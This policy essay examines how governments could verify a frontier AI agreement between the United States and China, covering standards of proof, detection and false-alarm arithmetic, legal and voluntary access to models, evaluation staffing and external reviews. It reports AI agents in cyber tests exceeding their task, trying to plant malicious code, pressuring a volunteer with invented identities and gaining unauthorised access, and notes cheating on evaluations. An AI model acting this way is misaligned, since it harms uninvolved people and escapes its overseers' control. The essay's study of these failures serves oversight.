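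A US government agency listed four things that determine how much verification is adequate: how friendly or hostile the states are, how much risk a violation would pose, how easily the other side could respond to one, and what political benefits the treaty would bring. SIPRI found the list too general to guide policy, but it works better as a forecasting checklist. For a limit on frontier AI between the United States and China, the first three suggest a strict standard, because the two are rivals, a hidden model could be dangerous, and a country that discovered it late might be unable to respond quickly.

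The standard of proof can also fall quickly when relations improve. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that the 2002 treaty with Russia needed no detailed verification because neither side had an interest in evading it. The missiles were much the same as those that had needed elaborate inspections a decade earlier.

The wording of a rule also affects the standard of proof. Gallagher notes that it is easier to confirm a positive than to prove a negative. A company can show that it registered and tested a particular model, but it is much harder for a country to show that nobody on its territory trained an unregistered one. Negotiators who expect sceptical legislatures could base as much of the agreement as possible on actions that parties can show they took, although someone would still have to look for undeclared data centres.

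### Access that reveals too much

Politicians who sincerely want proof may still refuse to give it. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states will keep arming even though each would prefer a deal.

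President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal shows how verification can also help an attacker. It would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air, to reduce the fear of surprise attack. But the US Air Force already had the weapons for a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked accurate information about where the targets were. Photographs taken to reassure the Americans would also have provided that information. The Soviet Union refused, and SIPRI considers the refusal more than simple obstruction.

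The problem is worse for technology with both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines such technology, and Daley draws on its comparison of missiles and biology. A missile silo is large, fixed and distinctive, so inspectors can count silos by satellite without learning much else. A fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who goes inside to find out may learn unrelated commercial secrets.

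AI data centres fall somewhere in between. They are big and use a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve customers, researchers, spies and soldiers. To check the size of a training run, a Verifier might ask how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how fast the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis, and where the bottlenecks are.

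### How the problems feed one another in AI

Daley's main argument is that solving one of these problems in AI can make another worse. The essay imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. The agreement limits nothing, and gives each country only a warning of what the other is doing. Even so, the two governments could get caught in a loop:

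1. The Prover fears what a rival could work out from the monitoring data, and restricts it.
2. With less data, the Verifier is less sure that the Prover is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the Verifier's country use this doubt to demand a stricter standard.
4. The stricter standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which gives the Prover more to fear.

AI speeds up the loop because the software that detects a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records, so a better monitoring system can make an agreement harder to reach. Even a series of totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combines it with satellite images, job advertisements and data on power use. The Prover also has to consider what a rival's future AI could infer from data stored today.

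Daley proposes two ways to slow the loop. The first is "filterability", which means building the monitoring system to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the Prover check what the Verifier collected, kept and passed on. An inspector's promise to ignore secrets would not be enough. For example, a device might report only that a run stayed below the threshold, after both sides had tested how much a clever analyst could learn from thousands of such reports. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that filterability works for a whole monitoring system against a hostile state.

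The second remedy is to test doubts before anyone can exploit them. Experts would agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to consider, try them out, disclose who paid for the work, and have others repeat the tests. They would publish ranges of uncertainty but keep the evasion methods secret. If a senator then claimed that a developer could hide a training run by splitting it among 20 sites, officials could cite a measured chance of detection. Daley wants short, repeated rounds of joint testing, much faster than the work of the Group of Scientific Experts. Testing would not remove politics, and it would not settle disputes if one side distrusted the panel.

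The argument rests on reasoning and historical analogy, and in at least one case the opposite happened and good monitoring lowered the demand for proof. By 2010, American inspectors had counted Russian missiles for 15 years under an earlier treaty, START I. The United States worried much less about hidden missiles than it had in the 1980s, so negotiators could make New START's inspections simpler and cheaper. AI verification could benefit in the same way if an early agreement lasted long enough, but knowledge about chips and training methods goes out of date faster than a count of missiles.

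Daley also assumes that both countries want warning of what the other is doing, and no monitoring technology can create that desire. A country that expects a lasting, decisive lead has little reason to give its rival any warning.

### What governments have accepted in the past

Past agreements show how much verification governments eventually accepted. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues used six variables to score the verification intensity of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. They gave the most weight (2.0 each) to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. They gave a weight of 1.5 each to whether inspections happen automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover. The independence of the inspectors and provisions on national monitoring, such as satellites, counted for less.

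| Agreement | Parties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | United States and Soviet Union | 58.69 |
| New START | United States and Russia | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | United States and Soviet Union | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran and a group of world powers | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Many states | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Many states | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Many states | 17.35 |
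| Seabed Treaty | Many states | 13.82 |

The scores follow the danger of the weapons only loosely, so danger alone doesn't explain how much proof governments demand. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but the treaty on biological weapons, which are among the most dangerous, scored less than a third as much as START I. Open Skies, which lets states fly over one another's territory, scored above the high-risk average.

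Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains these outliers better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other, while large groups of states usually settled for less. The Biological Weapons Convention fits this account. Gallagher describes how the George W. Bush administration withdrew support for talks on a verification protocol. The administration argued that the measures under discussion would miss small secret laboratories but reveal American security and commercial information, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

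The scores are a rough guide. They come from a two-day research event in April 2026, and the weights are a matter of judgement (users can change them in the online tool). Equal bargaining power hardly explains the Iran deal, under which inspectors checked only Iran. The sample also leaves out failed talks, such as the 1963 talks on a full test ban, so it can't show how much proof politicians demanded but did not get. A low score may also mean only that a treaty needed little checking.

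For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events to be more feasible than deep access to models and training data. Their results suggest that an agreement between two roughly equal AI powers could support much stricter verification than a global one. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to a New Books Network summary, that uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. A forecast of the adequacy standard therefore needs revising after every change of government on either side.

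An older theory predicts that demand for proof will rise as limits tighten. In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, reasoned that ten hidden weapons matter little when each side has thousands but a great deal when each has 50. By the same logic, governments would want more proof for a pause in AI development than for an exchange of warnings, because one hidden training run could put a cheat far ahead of rivals that had stopped. SIPRI objects that Wiesner assumed a constant level of distrust. Arsenals grew after 1961, and demand for proof grew with them. Wiesner's logic is still a sensible starting point for AI if forecasters estimate distrust separately.

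### What several imperfect checks achieve together

Once a government has some idea of the standard of proof politicians will demand, it can work out what would meet it. In SIPRI's example about nuclear tests, someone who wants assurance might demand a 90% chance of detection, while someone who only wants to deter cheating might accept 30%.

Several instruments can together reach 90% even if none does alone. Suppose a network tap, a power meter and a whistleblower programme would each detect a given violation 60% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so at least one will detect it 93.6% of the time. (This differs from the earlier case of four checks that each cover a different way of cheating, where the weakest check sets the overall rate.) Harack and colleagues likewise suggest that governments could adjust the level of certainty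 quite finely by adding mechanisms or using them more intensively.

The result depends on independence. The tap and the power meter both stand in data centres on the Prover's list, so a run in an unlisted building escapes both, and the whistleblower programme fails too if the staff there have never heard of it. Let *q* be the share of violations that a common weakness hides from all three checks. If each check still catches 60% of violations overall, the chance that at least one succeeds is

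(1 − *q*) × [1 − (1 − 0.6 / (1 − *q*))³]

| Violations hidden from all three by a common weakness | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93.6% |
| 10% | 86.7% |
| 20% | 78.8% |
| 30% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 60.0% |

With a shared weakness of only 10%, the checks miss the 90% standard, and adding more checks with the same weakness would not fix that. At 40%, the second and third checks add nothing. These figures are optimistic because real cheats would look for the shared weakness. A government in this position should pay for a check that fails for different reasons, such as satellite searches for unlisted buildings, before it improves the three it has.

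### The price of a false alarm

Sensitive checks also flag legal training runs. Suppose companies declare 1,000 training runs a year, all of them legal, and the verification system wrongly flags 1% of them. That would cause about ten disputes a year between governments that already distrust each other. A quota of three or even seven inspections would run out before inspectors had looked into them all. If there were also one real violation a year, inspectors would have to pick it out from about ten false alarms.

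Combining checks makes this worse if any single alarm is enough to start a dispute. The table assumes that each of the three checks catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of legal runs, and that their errors are independent.

| A dispute starts when | Violations caught | False disputes per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one check raises an alarm | 93.6% | About 30 |
| At least two do | 64.8% | 0.3 |
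| All three do | 21.6% | 0.001 |

A legislature that insists on 90% detection is therefore also accepting about 30 false disputes a year, probably without knowing it. Officials should present the two numbers together. One way to reduce these disputes is to let a single alarm trigger only a private technical question, and to make formal accusations only when a second check confirms the alarm or the answer is unsatisfactory.

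Privacy matters because a dispute can be damaging even if the Prover is innocent. SIPRI cites a US congressman who described how one faction leaks evidence of a violation as proof of cheating, another leaks contrary evidence as proof that nothing happened, and the process loses credibility. Mayhew and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the INF Treaty, which collapsed in 2019 after accusations that its commission could not resolve. They advise governments to raise concerns early and, where possible, confidentially, because positions harden once a dispute is public.

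### What to settle before talks begin

Three decisions would turn a vague demand for proof into a specification that engineers could work from.

Governments need to decide what size of violation matters. Harack and colleagues describe a perfect verification system that covers 80% of a Prover's computing hardware, and ask how much the other 20% should worry the Verifier. The answer depends on how many chips the Prover has, since a cheat would put the forbidden work in the part that nobody checks. A country with 20,000 chips would have 4,000 unchecked, while a country with a million would have 200,000, enough for at least two training runs the size of Gemini Ultra's. A standard should therefore name an absolute amount of compute, and negotiators should decide whether several smaller runs by related companies count as one.

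Politicians who ask for "90% detection" also need to say how soon the Verifier must detect a forbidden run. As Daley observes, a system that detects the run only after the developer has trained and copied the model gives no warning. Suppose a run takes 90 days and the two governments need 30 days to investigate an alarm and stop the work. The alarm must then come by day 60. If independent monthly checks each have a 60% chance of catching the run, the two checks made by then have a combined 84% chance of catching it in time. A third check on day 90 would raise the total to 93.6%, but it would come too late to stop the run.

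The hardest decision is who judges ambiguous evidence. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Patton and Podvig observe that the same facts can lead to an accusation or to quiet consultations, depending on the politics at the time. They recommend a clear procedure, like the one the IAEA uses for questions about nuclear safeguards. For AI, Daley suggests a technical secretariat, governed by both countries, to compare reports of chip use with other evidence and ask for access when something looked wrong. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Each government would still make the final judgement, so it also has to decide whose analysis its leaders will trust.

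During the first SALT talks, according to an account SIPRI cites, the CIA stopped automatically analysing intelligence on critical issues and passed it raw to National Security Advisor Henry Kissinger, who was running the negotiations. A member of Kissinger's staff recalled having to produce estimates of Soviet submarine production that made the Soviet proposals look moderate. A government can make such slanting harder by having its AI analysts report to someone who is not negotiating the agreement, and by giving their assessment, including their doubts, to the legislature and the leader at the same time.

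## Getting access to the frontier and keeping watch on it

Honest analysts still need access to the systems they report on. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* set out the aim of what is now AISI, which was to keep Britain and the world from being "caught off guard" by progress at the frontier. AISI became the best-funded government body of its kind, but in September 2026 it temporarily lost early access to the newest American models because the White House had asked two companies to hold them back.

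A government can see much of frontier AI development from outside, including chips, buildings, published research and any model on sale. It can learn about unreleased models only if someone gives it access or tells it about them.

### A monitoring routine

The table sets out one possible routine. A small team could run most of it without new laws, although the row on internal models depends on developers' cooperation or a legal duty.

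| What to track | Main sources | How often | Change that should trigger a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | The government's own tests, public benchmarks, open-weight downloads | At each major release | A score above the forecast range, or an open-weight model that catches up sooner than expected |
| Internal models | Developer briefings, legal notifications, company risk reports, staff | Monthly | A developer has a much stronger model than any it sells, or starts using one for its own research |
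| Chips | Sales figures, customs data, registers | Quarterly | A growing number of chips that nobody can trace |
| Data centres and power | Satellite images, planning applications, grid connections | Quarterly | A large site with no known owner or purpose |
| Research methods | Papers, conferences, conversations with researchers | Weekly | Developers shift computing to a stage of work that current instruments do not cover |
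| Incidents | Company reports, security agencies, whistleblowers | Continuously | A model does something its operators had assumed it would not do |

A review should be able to change what the team does. The team would recalculate the latest start date for each tool, check whether the tool would still work on the new systems, and ask for money or legal powers if the results had changed.

How often to test depends on how fast the thing being measured changes. A capability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) over the *m* months between tests. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, the tasks models can complete will be about 16% longer at each monthly test, 56% longer at each quarterly test, and almost six times as long in each annual report. Chips and buildings change more slowly, so quarterly checks are enough for them.

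The tests also have to be comparable. AISI found that raising an agent's computing limit changes both its measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. A government could run every model twice, once with a fixed computing budget, to compare it with older models, and once with the largest budget it can afford, to see what a well-funded user could get out of it.

Governments should write down their own triggers in advance rather than adopt those of companies, which revise theirs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons for such revisions, but if a government had used the company's threshold as its own trigger, the company it was monitoring would have changed that trigger.

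Internal models are the biggest gap in what most governments can see. In 2024 AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best available, which made sense when the main danger came from public release. By October 2026, AISI was warning in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. Anthropic's August report assesses one system that it calls only "Model 2". A government that tracked only product launches might not know that such a system existed.

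### Comparing the ways in

Governments have five main ways to learn about frontier models.

| Route | What the government can see | When | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off | Usually shortly before release | The company, or its home government, changes its mind |
| Legal duty | Whatever the law covers | Before or after release, depending on the law | The company keeps the model out of that market, or the law does not cover internal use |
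| Purchase or download | The public version | On release day | Safeguards hide some abilities, and the seller can refuse |
| Intelligence | Fragments about plans and internal models | Possibly months ahead | The government cannot reveal how it knows |
| Whistleblowers | Particular facts that worried an employee | Unpredictable | Staff are afraid, or do not know whom to tell |

Voluntary agreements have given outsiders their closest look at frontier models so far. As a trusted partner, AISI can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and measure what a model could do for someone who got past them. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study by the American evaluation group METR, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, with the companies' agreement.

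Buying access is the simplest route, and it also works for rivals' models. A government can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it for as long as it likes. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. But buyers get no access before release, and companies do not sell everything they make.

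Intelligence and tip-offs are most useful for deciding where to look. A government that can't reveal its source can still ask a developer a pointed question at the next monthly briefing, or send inspectors to a particular building if the law allows.

Only the last three routes exist today for a treaty between the United States and China. Neither government has a publicly known voluntary arrangement to test the other country's unreleased models, and neither country's laws bind companies that operate only in the other. A treaty would have to create that access.

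### What European law allows

The European Union has the broadest legal powers over frontier models. Its 2024 AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task, on the EU market. The law presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers often know from their plans that they will cross it, so the Commission may hear of a model before its training ends.

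Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can:

- demand documents and other information
- evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents do not settle whether the company complies or if it is investigating a systemic risk
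- require access to the model, including its source code
- order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model
- fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies that launched a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply with the rules. The 10²⁵ threshold will become outdated as training becomes more efficient, but the Commission can change it without a new law and can designate individual models that fall below it.

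These powers would cover much of what a Verifier needs under a rule on testing before release, but less of what it needs under a rule on automated AI research. The Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the market, so a model that an American laboratory uses only for its own experiments in California is largely out of reach. The Act also exempts military and national security uses. And a company that finds the duties too heavy can launch elsewhere first, which would leave the Commission without a model to inspect until the company launches in the EU.

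### Executive Order 14409

The American system relies much less on legal duties. The Trump administration had scrapped earlier security reviews as too burdensome. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the administration began to reconsider after Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws to release safely to the public. CAISI started new voluntary evaluations, and officials considered making reviews compulsory for all new models.

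In June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy paper by Mingyan Liu, explains how it works:

1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified set of benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the classified threshold. These become "covered frontier models".
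3. The government asks participating developers to make each covered model available to it for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, ahead of any wider release.

This regularly gives the US government a look at models before the public can use them. However, the order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that excelled at automating AI research but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify. The thirty-day maximum also adds at most a month to the four to seven months before an open-weight model catches up, which is too little to change the start date of any tool that takes years to build.

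Liu mainly objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. Liu proposes having the evaluation standards assessed by federally funded research centres, which already have secure premises and take no money from AI developers. Liu also wants the government to publish criteria for trusted partners, since there are none. Both changes would help with a treaty, because a foreign government has no reason to accept an American assurance that a model passed a test when both the test and the threshold are secret.

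In practice the government's influence has gone beyond the wording of the order. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI said it was restricting a new model's release at the administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the latest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) records a White House official's reply that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. A company that depends on its home government's goodwill may not see a request as voluntary.

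### Britain's 17 days

AISI has no legal power to make companies share models. On 24 September 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. It cited a senior American official who said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

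Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and offered it only to some American organisations. It was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give AISI early access. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Reuters' account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count 17 days between the first report and the reversal, and conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

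Seventeen days without early access did little lasting harm. But if a treaty on pre-release testing had made Britain responsible for certifying models, it could not have certified Mythos 5.1. A British law would not have fully solved the problem, because Parliament could fine a company for selling an untested model in Britain but can't make an American company defy the US government. Earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

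In April 2024 the British and American institutes signed a general agreement to test models jointly and share access to them, and later that year they tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI together. But the agreement did not prevent the request of 2026 either. A stronger one might specify that both governments test at the same time, on premises both trust, and set a maximum delay if one of them has an urgent security concern.

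AISI is not asking for compulsory powers. In October 2026 it said it wanted to contribute to technical standards, not to mandate requirements for developers. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the British government was planning some changes to legislation and a new system for responding to incidents. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which would give the US government one more source for the last row of the monitoring table.

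### When models under test acted against real people

Access also creates risks, as AISI discovered in late July 2026, two months before the American request. Its staff were comparing two simulated computer networks used to measure hacking ability, in which an AI agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes these choices as common practice in frontier evaluations.

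In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. Another agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

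The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They responded quickly and competently, but the three-day delay in detection shows that nobody was watching the agents as they worked.

Experts disagree about what the behaviour means. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, takes the behaviour more seriously because it has appeared at several developers that have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. AISI's evidence partly supports both views. Faulty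 instructions led some agents to believe the task had no permitted solution, but others broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI could not tell when the agents understood that their targets were real.

The figures are also a poor basis for estimating how often this would happen elsewhere. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, but the runs were not independent, because some agents built on what others had left behind.

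AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing after making three changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Staff now have to justify any internet access, which was previously standard in cyber tests. New monitoring tracks each evaluation as it runs and can block actions outside the evaluation's scope. AISI also redesigned the evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

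A centre that tests a rival's models under a treaty would need even stricter rules. If a Chinese model attacked a Chinese company from a test centre in Britain, Beijing could reasonably suspect the British. The centre should therefore have no outside connection by default and keep its own copies of any tools the tests require. People who did not design the tests should be able to stop them, and both governments should receive the record of what happened. After the incident, Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre made the general point that detecting a problem afterwards will not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

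The pause lasted about nine weeks. On AISI's estimated trend, the cyber tasks that frontier models can complete would have grown by more than a third in that time. Other work continued, and AISI published results on GPT-6 Astra in late September. A government with only one facility for dangerous tests could lose the ability to run them just when an incident has made leaders want answers. A second site, or an agreement to use an ally's, would reduce that risk.

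AISI explained that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Safety assumptions made for one generation of models should expire when the next arrives, unless someone renews them.

### How much an outside checker can conclude

Governments that can't test everything themselves will often have to judge a company's own evidence. Anthropic's 186-page August report is a useful test case. In it, the company argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe. METR reviewed two parts of the argument, with far more access for one than for the other.

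The October review covers misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

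Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They thought the evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not sure that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

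A reviewer with one confidential document can tell whether the argument holds together, which premise matters most, and whether the public version gives a fair picture. In this case, the most important premise was that the models were not yet capable enough, and it becomes less safe to rely on with each new model. The reviewer can't discover what the company left out or what it doesn't know.

Companies sometimes miss problems in their own systems. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the company's filters, which it had not noticed earlier. In July 2026, Anthropic also searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a test. The search missed a fourth, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment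 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this one came to light in August, because staff had to assemble raw transcripts to share with METR.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An outside Verifier could hardly check this result by random sampling, which works well when a fixed share of the records is false but badly when only a few are bad. If each of the four incidents sat in a single transcript, a Verifier would have to read about 250 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding even one. The Verifier would do better to run its own search with a different model, and to plant artificial incidents in the records to see whether the company's search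 finds them.

METR had much more access for its November review, which covers the risk that AI will automate research. Anthropic shared a private version of its Risk Report and extensive other data. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR was free to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

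That finding is much more useful to a government than a general verdict of "low", because it helps show whether an alarm should have gone off. More access may have made the finding possible, though the two reviews can't prove this because they cover different subjects. Extra access also doesn't always lead to a reassuring review. METR had also seen some non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's February report, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

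Critics doubt that METR can serve as a real check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The objection about authority is the strongest, and it also applies to AISI. METR has published unwelcome findings, which suggests that closeness has not silenced it. But those findings depended on a company choosing to open its files, and a company that had broken a treaty would be much less likely to do so.

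### Signs of falling behind

A government can gradually lose touch with the frontier even while its staff stay busy and keep publishing reports. A few measurements would show when this is happening.

The simplest measure is the number of days between officials first learning of a model and its release. If this number falls towards zero, officials are finding out about models only when the public does. The team should record it separately for each company, because an average would hide a developer that gives no notice if another gives two months.

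Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to the August blog post, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have reached their ceiling, and the company still considers this risk low but with less confidence. Once every new model passes a test, it can still confirm that models are capable, but it can't show how much better the latest is than the last. A government should start building a harder test while the best model still fails a good part of the current one. Models may also get high scores by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so staff need to read transcripts as well as scores.

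The delay between an event and its discovery is another measure. It was three days for AISI's incident and about seven months for Anthropic's fourth incident. A Verifier should aim for a delay much shorter than a typical training run.

Finally, officials could try to write one page on the strongest unreleased model at each leading developer, describing what it can do, what the company uses it for, and how the officials know this. Blank pages would show where access has failed. If a page relied entirely on the company's own account, officials would need a second source before any government based a treaty on it.

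## Hiring and keeping the experts

To write a useful page about an unreleased model, an official has to understand how developers build such models. Most people with that knowledge can earn far more at the companies a government wants to check. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, reports that the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000 a year. Almost no American federal employee in a technical job can earn more than $195,200. Meta reportedly offered one of the most sought-after researchers $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026).

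No government will win a bidding war at those salaries. But a verification team needs only dozens of people, and some experts will take a pay cut for work they can't do anywhere else. Britain has shown that a government can hire such experts, though it has had more trouble keeping the people who lead them.

### Which skills to own

A government should directly employ experts it may need at short notice and those who will help judge whether someone has broken the rules. It can borrow experts whose skills it needs only occasionally.

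| Skill | Work in verification | Own or borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Test models, reconstruct training runs, think of new ways to cheat | Own a core team, and refresh it with people on short terms |
| Chip and network hardware | Check servers, taps and enclosures for tampering | Own a few engineers who can judge other people's designs, and borrow chip designers |
| Security | Guard the Prover's secrets, try to break the team's own tools | Own the guards, and borrow some of the attackers |
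| Inspection | Visit sites, count chips, interview staff | Own, with training from nuclear and chemical inspectors |
| Law | Draft powers, advise on what counts as a breach | Own one or two lawyers, and borrow treaty specialists |
| Diplomacy | Negotiate access, handle disputes | Borrow from the foreign ministry |

Some jobs need several of these skills in one person. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised for a Chief Research Officer with a record of original research in frontier AI, experience of running large scientific programmes, credibility with the leading companies and the independence of a public servant. Very few people fit that description, and a government that starts looking for one only after signing a treaty will probably wait a long time.

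Security clearance also takes time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, and not every job needs vetting. But according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the middle level of British clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the country, and the highest level at least ten. A foreign chip-security expert could start work on tamper-proof enclosures within weeks and still be unable to read the intelligence on what they must withstand. The United States has a similar problem because most employees of American AI developers are foreign nationals, according to Mahmood.

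### Four ways to staff the work

A government can build its own institute, use national laboratories, hire contractors or take people on loan from AI companies. American national laboratories include federally funded research and development centres, non-profit bodies that work mainly for the government department that sponsors them. The table roughly compares these options.

| Model | Speed | Cost | Independence | Handling of secrets |
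|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house institute | Slow: about two years to a full team | Government pay plus allowances | No company money, but ministers control the budget | Good once staff have clearance |
| National laboratory | Fast if a contract exists | Moderate salaries, high overheads | Depends on its sponsoring department | Best: cleared staff and secure buildings |
| Contractors | Fast | Usually the highest daily rate | Doubtful if they also work for AI companies | Varies, and knowledge leaves with them |
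| Company secondees | Fast | Low if the company shares the cost | Weakest | Poor: they may see a rival's secrets |

Building an institute takes time, even with political backing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 and had a "100-person technical team" by August 2025, according to its job advertisement *Research Director*. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a separate British unit that builds AI tools for government, also started in November 2023, with 30 people. By September 2024 it had 43 of its planned 70 staff, a net gain of 13 in about ten months (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*).

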